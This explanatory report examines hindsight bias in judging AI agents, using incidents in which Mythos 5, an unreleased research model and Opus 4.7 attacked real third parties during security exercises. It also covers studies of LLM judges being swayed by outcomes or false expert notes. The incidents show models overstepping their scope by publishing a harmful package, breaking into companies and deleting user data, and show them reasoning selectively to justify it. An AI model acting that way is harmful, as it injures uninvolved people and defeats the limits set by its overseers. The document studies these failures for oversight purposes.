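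Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut down the target machine on schedule. The model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target in four runs, and deleted a user's account in at least one of them.

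### From operational failure to recklessness

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones, because designers of such exercises commonly add realistic details. The one exception was Mythos 5, which Anthropic said should not have gone to such lengths to publish the package, whatever it believed.

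By the end of August, Anthropic had partly revised its assessment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models alongside the operational ones, but adds that the set-up of the tests contributed. Anthropic published its full assessment on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The faults were "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said it believed.

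Anthropic's September ranking of the incidents doesn't match the harm they caused. In July it had identified the Opus 4.7 attacks as the most serious in their impact, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that all 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them, and the registry removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 had no reason to expect that only security vendors would install the package or that the registry would remove it so quickly.

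In both assessments, Anthropic judged its own models. In September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of that run.

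### What Mythos 5 wrote, and what it answered

The most damaging evidence against Mythos 5 is in its own written reasoning, well before it did any harm. At action 81 of 1,881, it wrote that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that publishing the package in the real registry would be a real-world attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic reported in July that its reasons included not recognising the certificate authorities for its connections and the system date being in 2026. It published the package about 1,300 actions later, and Anthropic found no systematic test in between of whether the internet was real.

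The need for such a test was obvious at the time, because Mythos 5 had itself raised the question and written down what depended on the answer. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent, and a reviewer could reach the same conclusion by reading the transcript only up to the moment of publication.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record because models don't always write down what influences them, so Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, and that its reading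 of the evidence became more biased as the run went on.

The 88% figure is less reliable than it looks. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a similar question just before the model committed to the plan, and only 10% of answers acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems. Answers also depended on who would supposedly read them, and the share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it contradicted itself in 56% of cases by saying it was certain there was no risk. It stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

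Even if the model did believe it was in a simulation, that belief did not justify continuing. At action 81 Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real, and in one sampled answer Mythos 5 put it at 5%. Suppose that stopping would certainly have prevented the harm, so that q = 1 and the deferral threshold is c/L. A 5% risk is above that threshold whenever the harm is more than 20 times as bad as abandoning a test run. When Anthropic pressed the point, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, which raises the multiple to between 50 and 100. Attacking strangers' systems is plausibly far more than 100 times as bad as abandoning a test run. Anthropic's July argument did not address the fact that a model can reasonably think it is probably in a simulation and still have good reason to stop.

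### The isolated-evidence test

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without the preceding context, to a fresh instance of the same model and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or 1% of all actions by Anthropic's count. (The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so the percentage presumably refers to a sample.) In 72% of cases its reasoning described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

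The fresh instances didn't know how the run had ended, so the outcome cannot have influenced their answers. This makes the test better than asking a human reviewer who has read about the 15 infected systems. But the fresh instances were not in the same position as Mythos 5 when it made its decision.

Part of the gap arises because Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly whether each output looked real, while Mythos 5 was working on a task and received credit only if it happened to comment. This can't account for most of the gap, because Mythos 5 treated more than 98% of the outputs it did comment on as simulated.

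A bigger problem is that the fresh instances had not read the prompt. The people running the exercise had explicitly told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and it had correctly recognised that the exercise it started in was artificial. That was legitimate evidence, even though the statement about internet access turned out to be false. Someone who finds a realistic banknote in a box marked "stage props" should be slower to call it real than someone who finds it in the street. To judge Mythos 5 ex ante, a reviewer has to take into account the evidence it had from the prompt.

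Anthropic also reports no control test using outputs from a convincing simulation. The fresh instances called real outputs real 79% of the time, but the value of that figure as evidence depends on how often they would call simulated outputs real too. False alarms also made the X-ray useless in Baron and Hershey's cancer case.

Suppose that, after reading the prompt, Mythos 5 thinks there is a 5% chance that the internet it is using is real. If fresh instances would also call 70% of simulated outputs real, seeing them judge one output real should raise that probability only to 5.6%. If they would call only 10% of simulated outputs real, the same judgement should raise it to 29%, and a second, independent one to 77%. The outputs were not really independent, though, because a good replica of the internet would make all of them look real. The published figure is consistent with either rate.

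Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are common. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. They also ran eight models through 100 security exercises in which every outside service was simulated. In their written reasoning, seven of the eight, including Mythos 5, stated that the services were real more often than they stated that the services were simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded from a certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These counts cover whole runs rather than single outputs, so they don't supply the missing rate, but they make it hard to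 assume that the rate is low.

Anthropic ran a fairer version of the comparison on the research model, which spent a long stretch of its run debating whether the internet was real. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had judged 31% to be. Since both were considering the same question, this 35-point gap is better evidence of bias than the 78-point gap for Mythos 5, but the comparison still leaves out the prompt. When Anthropic replayed the debate in its original context, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Anthropic counts this as frequent misinterpretation, but a model that had been told there was no internet could equally have reached the same answer consistently by reading mixed evidence fairly. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies.

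Järviniemi and colleagues made up for the missing control by examining the arguments themselves. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking that the maintainer of a software project was simulated. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its presence doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. Another argument was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also repeated its argument that a date in 2026 must be fake, although the model had been deployed in June 2026.

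All the invalid arguments the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they take this as a sign of "motivated reasoning". Hindsight may have helped them a little in finding these arguments, because they knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice flaws more readily in arguments for a conclusion they know to be false. But the circular argument and the one about the date would be just as bad if the maintainer had been simulated, and a reviewer can see that without knowing whether the maintainer was real.

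### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often many times, to see what else it might have done. If the researcher first edits the transcript, the results also show what the choice depended on. The model keeps its prompt, history and plan, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the isolated-evidence test.

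Anthropic resampled five turns of Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system in some runs and signs of a fake one in others. With the signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs in every condition. In one run, the model wrote that the registry looked like the real one "or a very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

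This changed only when Anthropic added an unambiguous line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It therefore had to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop, whereas a sensible threshold when strangers could be harmed would be a few per cent at most.

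This is better evidence than the 79% for a reviewer who wants to judge the decision ex ante. A model that acts at the same rate whether the signs suggest a real company or a fake one is choosing badly in both cases, and the finding would stand even if the internet had turned out to be simulated. The evidence is still limited, because the edited transcripts contained the model's earlier steps towards the plan, a Claude model made up the tool responses, and another graded the results. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is a little surprising, since the written reasoning had misled the researchers in July.

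Interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal state, added little evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool translated the model's internal activity as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic warns that this tool's output can be made up and considers the result weak evidence.

Anthropic then tested a reminder of scope by inserting a user message, just before a harmful step, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 stopped in none of the replays. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of them. The rate fell to 55% after one intervening turn of the model's own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

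The reminder gave Mythos 5 an explicit limit, whereas the original prompt had left the model to judge the risk, so it cannot show that the model should have stopped without one. It does show that even an explicit limit held only weakly once the model was busy with a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar when they replayed their own incident from a summary of the model's earlier work. With 16 added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays, although when asked, it usually answered that doing so was out of scope and would harm someone. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

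The original wording made matters worse because "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment. When a model finds that claim to be false, it is unclear whether the internet is fake or the prompt is wrong. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies in both cases. In August Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models to phrase boundaries as instructions, which is a sound lesson from the incidents whether or not the models were at fault.

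The same conduct can also look harmless. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every such run it had written that the whole setting, or at least the people in it, were fake. This time it was right. A reviewer who judged by results would clear Mythos 5 here but blame it for the same choice on the real internet. Anthropic raises one good reason for leniency, which is that the model's inference was justified if the simulation was poor enough to be recognizable as fake. Whether it was justified depends on the clues the model had, which a reviewer can look up, and not on whether the guess was correct.

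### The research model that stopped

In July Anthropic singled out the research model for praise because it had recognised that its target was real and stopped without being told to, which the company called "the behavior we most want to see". Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but cited the stop as one reason for "cautious optimism" and suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

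For the September assessment, Anthropic repeatedly replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, letting it continue for up to ten actions each time. The model stood down in 5.5% of the replays and carried on in the rest. If it had carried on in the original run too, Anthropic would have had a third model that kept attacking and no good example to contrast with the other two.

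This is outcome bias in the model's favour, like the insurance system that mishandles a claim that then settles without trouble. Here, though, the decision to stop was correct given what the model knew, and the model made it for the right reason. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. A reviewer should therefore approve of that single decision. But it was lucky that the model made it at all, and the mistake was to treat one good decision as the model's usual behaviour.

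Anthropic could not establish whether the model would have stopped later if it had carried on at that point, so it is unclear how lucky the stop was. If the model had a new 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 400 actions about 90% of the time, so only the timing was lucky. If the replays that carried on would have kept doing so, the model might never have stopped. Either way, it had started breaking into other systems more than 450 actions before it stopped.

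The July comparison wasn't entirely wrong either, because the research model was more inclined to stop than most. When Anthropic replayed the same moment with eight other models, seven of them stood down less than 1% of the time. Only Mythos 5.1, a newer model, stood down more often than the research model, at about 14%. The research model stood down about one time in eighteen, a rate nobody could have worked out from a single transcript.

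A reviewer should apply the same test to runs that went badly, since a harmful action might also be rare. It was not rare in this case, as all four Opus 4.7 runs ended in an attack on the same company. When Anthropic resampled the transcript it had studied most closely, the model acted on the company's systems in about 69% of replays, although in most of those it only read data. Few reviewers can check this, because resampling requires access to the model and the transcript. A company that uses someone else's agent may have only one run to judge from.

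### What each model knew about its authority

The models needed to know both whether the internet was real and whether they were allowed to attack the target. The first doesn't settle the second, because a real company can agree to take part in an exercise and a simulated system can be off limits. Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether the internet was real and still attacked.

| Model | What it took its target to be | What it checked | What stopped it in resampling |
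| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | No systematic test after early doubts | A statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | Tested the internet at length and drew the wrong conclusion | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Almost never questioned its authority | A note from the user prohibiting access |

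Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether the model was authorised to access the system. The model's reasons were that the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. It questioned who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

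Follow-up questions of that kind, or simply being questioned, can lead a model to the answer the questioner wants. Anthropic got a more useful result from a more neutral question, which asked Opus 4.7 to divide its probability among several descriptions of the target. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. On those numbers, attacking made sense only if the harm to an unrelated company was less than four times the loss from stopping. Since the attack included deleting user data, this looks like the clearest missed deferral of the three.

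Anthropic judges Opus 4.7 less harshly than Mythos 5, which may be right for its purpose of finding out which model had the more worrying disposition. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted on the site from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read. A direct note from the user cut the share to zero. A record showing that the company was real and years old made no difference, as one would expect, since the model already believed this. Opus 4.7 needs a clear rule, whereas Mythos 5 might find a reason to ignore one. But this concerns how the models would behave in future, and Opus 4.7 had the weaker excuse for not stopping at the time, because it knew it was handling real people's data.

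The research model's excuse was also poor. It concluded that the neighbouring systems were in scope because it thought they were targets set up for other contestants. Even if they had been, nothing in its task permitted it to attack them, and in some of its answers to later questions it said that it would not attack other contestants' targets.

In the model's defence, it had no proper way to hand the task back. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Once it was debating whether the internet was real, only 40% of replays ended that way within ten turns. The instruction worked best before the model had begun to look for another route.

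In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that the exercise was now impossible, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried the command seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The broken command was Anthropic's fault and explains why the run continued, but not why the model broke into the machine, which it could have left alone even while the exercise was still running.

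## AI models as reviewers of other agents' decisions

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents like these. Reading them at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a year, and a run as long as Mythos 5's takes far more than a minute to read. Many transcripts also require expert knowledge to follow (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026, *Grounded but Not Immune*). Companies therefore increasingly leave the reading to language models, which researchers call judges when they do this work. Some judges only read, while others can also run code or query a database to check what the agent did.

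An AI model that reviews another agent's decisions could easily have acquired the same hindsight bias as the anaesthetists and mock jurors, even though it has no colleague to protect and no angry customer to deal with. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings.

### The same act with two endings

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one of them, each model read about a person's risky act and estimated how likely it was to end badly. The researchers then showed the model its estimate and an ending that was either harmful or neutral, and asked it to rate the probability of harm again. The model also rated how good the person's reasons were for expecting no harm, how reckless,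 negligent and blameworthy the person was, and how much punishment they deserved.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave significantly harsher ratings on all six measures after a harmful ending, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. The largest effect in people was 0.83. Gemini Pro changed only its two probability ratings, but it gave 28 usable answers out of 100.

Part of this gap arises because the models' answers vary less. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for a hundred answers from one model and 1.62 for answers from a hundred people, so the same shift in points amounts to nearly twice as many standard deviations for a model. With the models' spread, the human effect of 0.83 would be about 1.5, close to the smallest of the models' effects. The largest effects probably also reflect bigger shifts, although a small shift can produce a huge effect size when a model gives almost the same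 answer every time.

The result also weakens the case for a remedy that looked promising for people, which is to have reviewers record an estimate before they learn the outcome. The models could see their earlier estimates and still changed their ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń's human participants also changed their ratings after writing down estimates first. However, reviewers can easily revise their own guesses, and a measured accident rate in the file might do more to keep their ratings steady.

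In the other experiment, each model saw both endings together. GPT-4 rated probability, recklessness and negligence about the same for both, though it still assigned more blame and punishment after harm. It put the probability at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable answers, so its consistency on that question is not very informative. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73 standard deviations, while the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, five of the six effects grew. Showing a judge the alternative ending is easy, but a company would have to test whether it helps with its own judge.

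All four models are now old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, and classed 44% as expired and 34% as weakened. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, only three persisted or grew stronger. Most of the expired findings were about tasks that models failed at, such as counting letters, while those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement. Hindsight bias may therefore have survived, but there is little reason to expect an effect as large as Claude 2.1's in a model from late 2026.

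Other biases have been smaller in stronger judges but still present. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often judges reversed their preference between two answers when the answers swapped places. The smallest model reversed its preference in 32% of cases, and the stronger MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, studied models that saw complete patient timelines, including what happened later. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, summarizes the result as "hindsight-sensitive shifts", which indicates that the later entries affected the models' judgements but not by how much. Judges that read whole transcripts similarly see what happened after the agent's decision, so the finding is a reason to worry about them.

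Two studies of models that answer questions about the past suggest that telling a judge to disregard what happened later does little to prevent hindsight bias. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts, such as stock prices and decisions of the US central bank. Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date removed most of its claims to know the answer already, but left its accuracy unchanged. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *ExAnte*, also found that models often use later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff date.

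An instruction can thus change what a model writes about its knowledge without changing what knowledge it uses, so a judge's statement that it ignored the accident is weak evidence that it did. But these models had learned the facts in training, where no user could remove them. A judge usually learns of an accident from the file, and a company can remove that information before the judge reads it.

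### Clues in a file written afterwards

Editing out the outcome is hard. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examines tests in which a model plays a doctor. The model reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. Test builders usually base the description on hospital notes that doctors finished after they knew the diagnosis. If the model orders an examination that the patient never had, a second model generates a made-up result, often with access to the final diagnosis.

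Builders have worried mostly about the invented results, and about descriptions that name the diagnosis outright. Zhu and colleagues found that giving the second model the diagnosis barely mattered for laboratory results. It raised the accuracy with which a separate program could work out the diagnosis from those results by at most 1.4 percentage points. The descriptions mattered far more. Four models read three versions of the same 1,053 cases and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

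| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the kind used in these tests | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the diagnosis terms lowered every score by a similar amount, so the gaps remained. The remaining clues were mostly words for symptoms. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, points to bleeding in the gut, but a filter for disease names will not catch it. The text doesn't show whether the patient mentioned the symptom on arrival or a doctor who knew the diagnosis picked it out of a dozen complaints.

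For this reason Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. Their data included no account of the illness written by a doctor when the patient arrived, so the reconstruction probably left out some things the hospital legitimately knew. The gap itself seems reliable, since it reappeared in 1,091 other patients, at 11 points for the summaries and 18 for the discharge histories. Writing style doesn't fully explain it, because rewriting the reconstruction in the style of the summaries added only 1.5 points.

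The models in this study made their own diagnoses rather than reviewing someone else's, but the same problem can arise in an incident file. Suppose an engineer writes up the clean-up script for a judge and leaves out that one database was live. The write-up might still mention that one name had no date in it, that the agent didn't check when each database last received data, and that the sales team used the same server. All three facts were true and available before the run, but the engineer chose them out of hundreds because of the accident. A judge could infer from them that something went wrong. Even a judge that didn't would see only warning signs and overestimate the risk.

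Zhu and colleagues recommend building test cases from what the hospital documented when the patient arrived. The equivalent for an agent is the unedited transcript up to the decision, because nobody selected its contents with the outcome in mind. The point where the transcript stops can still hint at the outcome, though. If every transcript in a review ends just before a deletion, the reviewer can easily guess that the deletions caused harm.

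### Paired discrimination

A company could check its judge by measuring recall, the share of known faulty runs that the judge flags. In Mohammadi (2026), *trajectory-judge*, recall makes a judge appear to detect faults that it could not have detected.

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure for refunds. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then made 300 faulty ones, each by changing one step in a correct run. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final message to the customer unchanged. In one of these types, the agent pays a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. If the customer is eligible for the full amount, skipping the check does no harm, which makes the case similar to a harmless missed deferral.

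One judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, read only the customer's request and the agent's final message. For these four types of fault, that text was the same in the faulty runs as in the correct ones. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often, so these rates are not evidence that it could spot the faults.

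Paired discrimination corrects for this by taking the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracting the share it flags of the correct runs they came from. It was zero for the four types of fault that left the message unchanged. Across all six types, the judge's recall was 61%, but its paired discrimination was only 16 percentage points.

Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate would have overstated its skill at detecting some faults. The judge flagged 33% of correct runs on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 76% depending on the kind of request. It flagged 73% of the faults that led to a wrong refund but left the message unchanged, which is 40 points above that average. These faults were concentrated in requests that the judge tended to flag anyway, so subtracting the rate for the matching correct runs leaves no apparent skill.

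A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, read every step and flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. The judge would look nearly perfect to a company that tested it only on accident files.

The instructions greatly affected how well the larger model detected faults. When Mohammadi gave it every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the final message unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the final message, its paired discrimination on those faults was 0.69, compared with 1 when it checked each step. Even when told to check each step, it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the final message.

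Model judges have a known weakness that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in reasoning and looks only at whether the final answer is correct. This is closely related to outcome bias, and telling the judge to go through the steps is a sensible precaution against both.

The faults in Mohammadi's study are easier to judge than most deferral decisions, because each one departs from a known correct run and most of them break a written procedure. The two models are also small by the standards of late 2026. But the method would work for deferral. A tester could take one run of the clean-up script and make a second version in which the listing shows new data arriving in one of the "old" databases. If a judge model's verdict is that the agent should have asked in both versions, the verdict does not depend on the new data.

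### A false note from an expert

Judges often receive a file with extra material attached, such as a severity label or a colleague's comment. Brown and colleagues tested how much a misleading comment affects a judge that can check the facts itself. Their four judges had the agent's full transcript and tools for examining its work, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without a comment, then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

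The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but still failed the run because the expert had supposedly found unmet requirements. Even a comment from someone who admitted to only skimming the run led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

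Brown and colleagues had another model compare the judge's work with and without the note. It classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Those judges were also more likely to defer to it when they had investigated for longer. Hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt, so investigating didn't necessarily make the judges more suggestible.

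Listening to an expert is not a mistake in itself. The judge had no way of knowing that the researchers had made the expert up. A real expert's confident finding would be useful evidence in a case the judge found difficult, but it is poor evidence against 200 rows that the judge has just counted.

On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success. The exception was a set of programming tasks, where passing tests may have made a claim of success easier to believe. In an incident review, a label such as "serious incident" also suggests failure, and a judge has no reason to discard it because it is usually true, whereas the expert in the experiment was invented. The judges in the experiment could also look up the right answer. No database query can settle whether an agent should have asked, so a cue may have more influence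 on that judgment, although nobody has measured this.

In a related task, one of the Claude judges looked for particular kinds of error, and the wording of the notes it received also mattered. A note stating that an error was present influenced it far more than a note asking it to check for one. A company would therefore do better to ask "Should the agent have asked first?" than "Why did the agent fail to ask?" Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them, and they also led judges to reject some correct notes. Having several copies of a judge vote is unlikely to help much, because *When the Judge Changes* found that the copies' errors were not independent.

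### The missing experiment

None of these experiments asked a model whether an agent should have deferred. The most direct test would give a judge the same decision with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome, but no published study seems to have done this. Almeida and colleagues came closest, but their cases were about people, their models date from 2023, and none of their ratings concerned asking for permission.

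A test for hindsight bias in an AI judge would start from transcripts that stop at the agent's decision. One copy of each would end there, another would continue with a harmless result, and a third would continue with the loss of a database. A fresh session of the judge would read each copy, estimate the probability of harm at the moment of decision, and say whether the agent should have asked. The difference between the judge's answers for the two endings would measure the effect of the outcome. The probability estimates would help show whether the bad outcome had distorted the judge's view of the risk or only made it rate the decision more harshly.

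The copies without an outcome would show whether a clean result makes the judge too lenient, an accident makes it too harsh, or both. They would also reveal any harshness unrelated to outcomes. Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned people for using Bayes' rule on a problem where the models had used it themselves. A judge with this inconsistency might fault an agent for reasoning that databases with such names are rarely live, even though it would estimate the risk the same way.

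In half of the cases, the agent should be shown asking first. These cases end well when the engineer finds a live database on the list, and disappointingly when the engineer approves a harmless script after an hour's delay. Without them, the test could show that accidents make judges too strict but would not detect any tendency to treat reasonable questions as needless.

Most companies could afford to test whether a case's ending changes a model's verdict. If verdicts split about evenly, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two endings would take about 400 cases per ending, or fewer if every case appears with both. The cases would have to be different, because a model's repeated answers to the same case vary too little to substitute for new cases. Nakayashiki, who studied how models write lessons from outcomes, made about 124,000 model calls for $543. Agent transcripts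 are longer than those prompts, but a few thousand calls would still be affordable.

The cases would also have to include some where the agent clearly should have asked and some where it clearly shouldn't have. The smaller judge in Mohammadi's study flagged every correct run and nearly every faulty one. A judge that always says the agent should have asked will give the same verdict after a good ending as after a bad one, so it would appear free of outcome bias.

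## Physicians' decisions after a patient was harmed

Most of the harm from a biased judgment of an AI agent comes later, if the judgment changes how often the next agent asks before acting. Researchers can study a similar effect in medicine, because health records show how a doctor treated the next patient after a bad outcome. The next patient is a different person, so the last patient's outcome should usually make little difference to the treatment.

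### Obstetricians who switch after a complication

In a 2021 study in *Science*, the health economist Manasvini Singh examined more than 86,000 deliveries by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years. Childbirth suits such a study because there are only two options, a vaginal delivery or a caesarean section. Singh compared what physicians did after a delivery with complications and after a delivery of the same type without them. In *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, published in The Conversation, she gives the example of a physician whose last patient haemorrhaged during a vaginal delivery. That physician is more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient, even if nothing about that patient calls for one.

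The shift was small. Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) reports that complications in a vaginal delivery raised the likelihood of a caesarean for the next patient by up to 3.6%, and complications in a caesarean raised the likelihood of a vaginal delivery by up to 3.4%. Singh suggests in Quartz's *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section* that each physician has a personal threshold for performing a caesarean, which a complication in a vaginal delivery may lower a little. Her study did not focus on the mechanism.

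The next patients did slightly worse. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, report a higher probability that the mother or baby died, a lower probability that the patient was discharged home, and more outpatient visits. They add that the switching persisted across 2,560 versions of the statistical model and after Singh controlled for fatigue, patient volume, scheduled caesareans and similarity between patients.

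Singh also estimated that complications lead to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital per year. The second estimate looks too high. Even if every complicated caesarean raised the chance of a vaginal delivery by the full 3.4 percentage points, 50 extra vaginal deliveries would require about 1,470 complicated caesareans a year, and the hospitals in the data averaged only about 2,050 deliveries of all kinds. Hospital records make it hard to tell which deliveries were inappropriate.

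Researchers call this pattern "win-stay/lose-shift" because people repeat a choice that worked and change one that didn't. The obstetricians moved away from whichever method had just gone wrong, rather than becoming more cautious in general. If the people who set agents' permissions did the same, they would require agents to ask more questions after an accident and fewer after a harmful delay. The two errors might then roughly cancel out, though a study of a blood-thinning drug gives some reason to doubt it.

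### Warfarin after a bleed and after a stroke

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause blood clots that lead to a stroke. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor can harm a patient by prescribing it or by not prescribing it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used health records from Ontario to compare how doctors reacted to each kind of harm.

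Choudhry and colleagues found 530 physicians who had a patient with a major bleed while taking warfarin, and who saw other patients with the same heart condition both in the 90 days before the bleed and in the 90 days after. For each physician, they compared the last of these other patients before the bleed with the first one after it. Among the earlier patients, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of the later ones. They made the same comparison for 704 physicians who had a patient with a stroke while not taking warfarin, and the share receiving it barely changed, from 36.9% to 35.9%.

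The researchers repeated both comparisons with patients from later in the year. The table shows the odds that a patient received warfarin, relative to the odds before the event and adjusted for the patients' own risks. A value of 1 means no change.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
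| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

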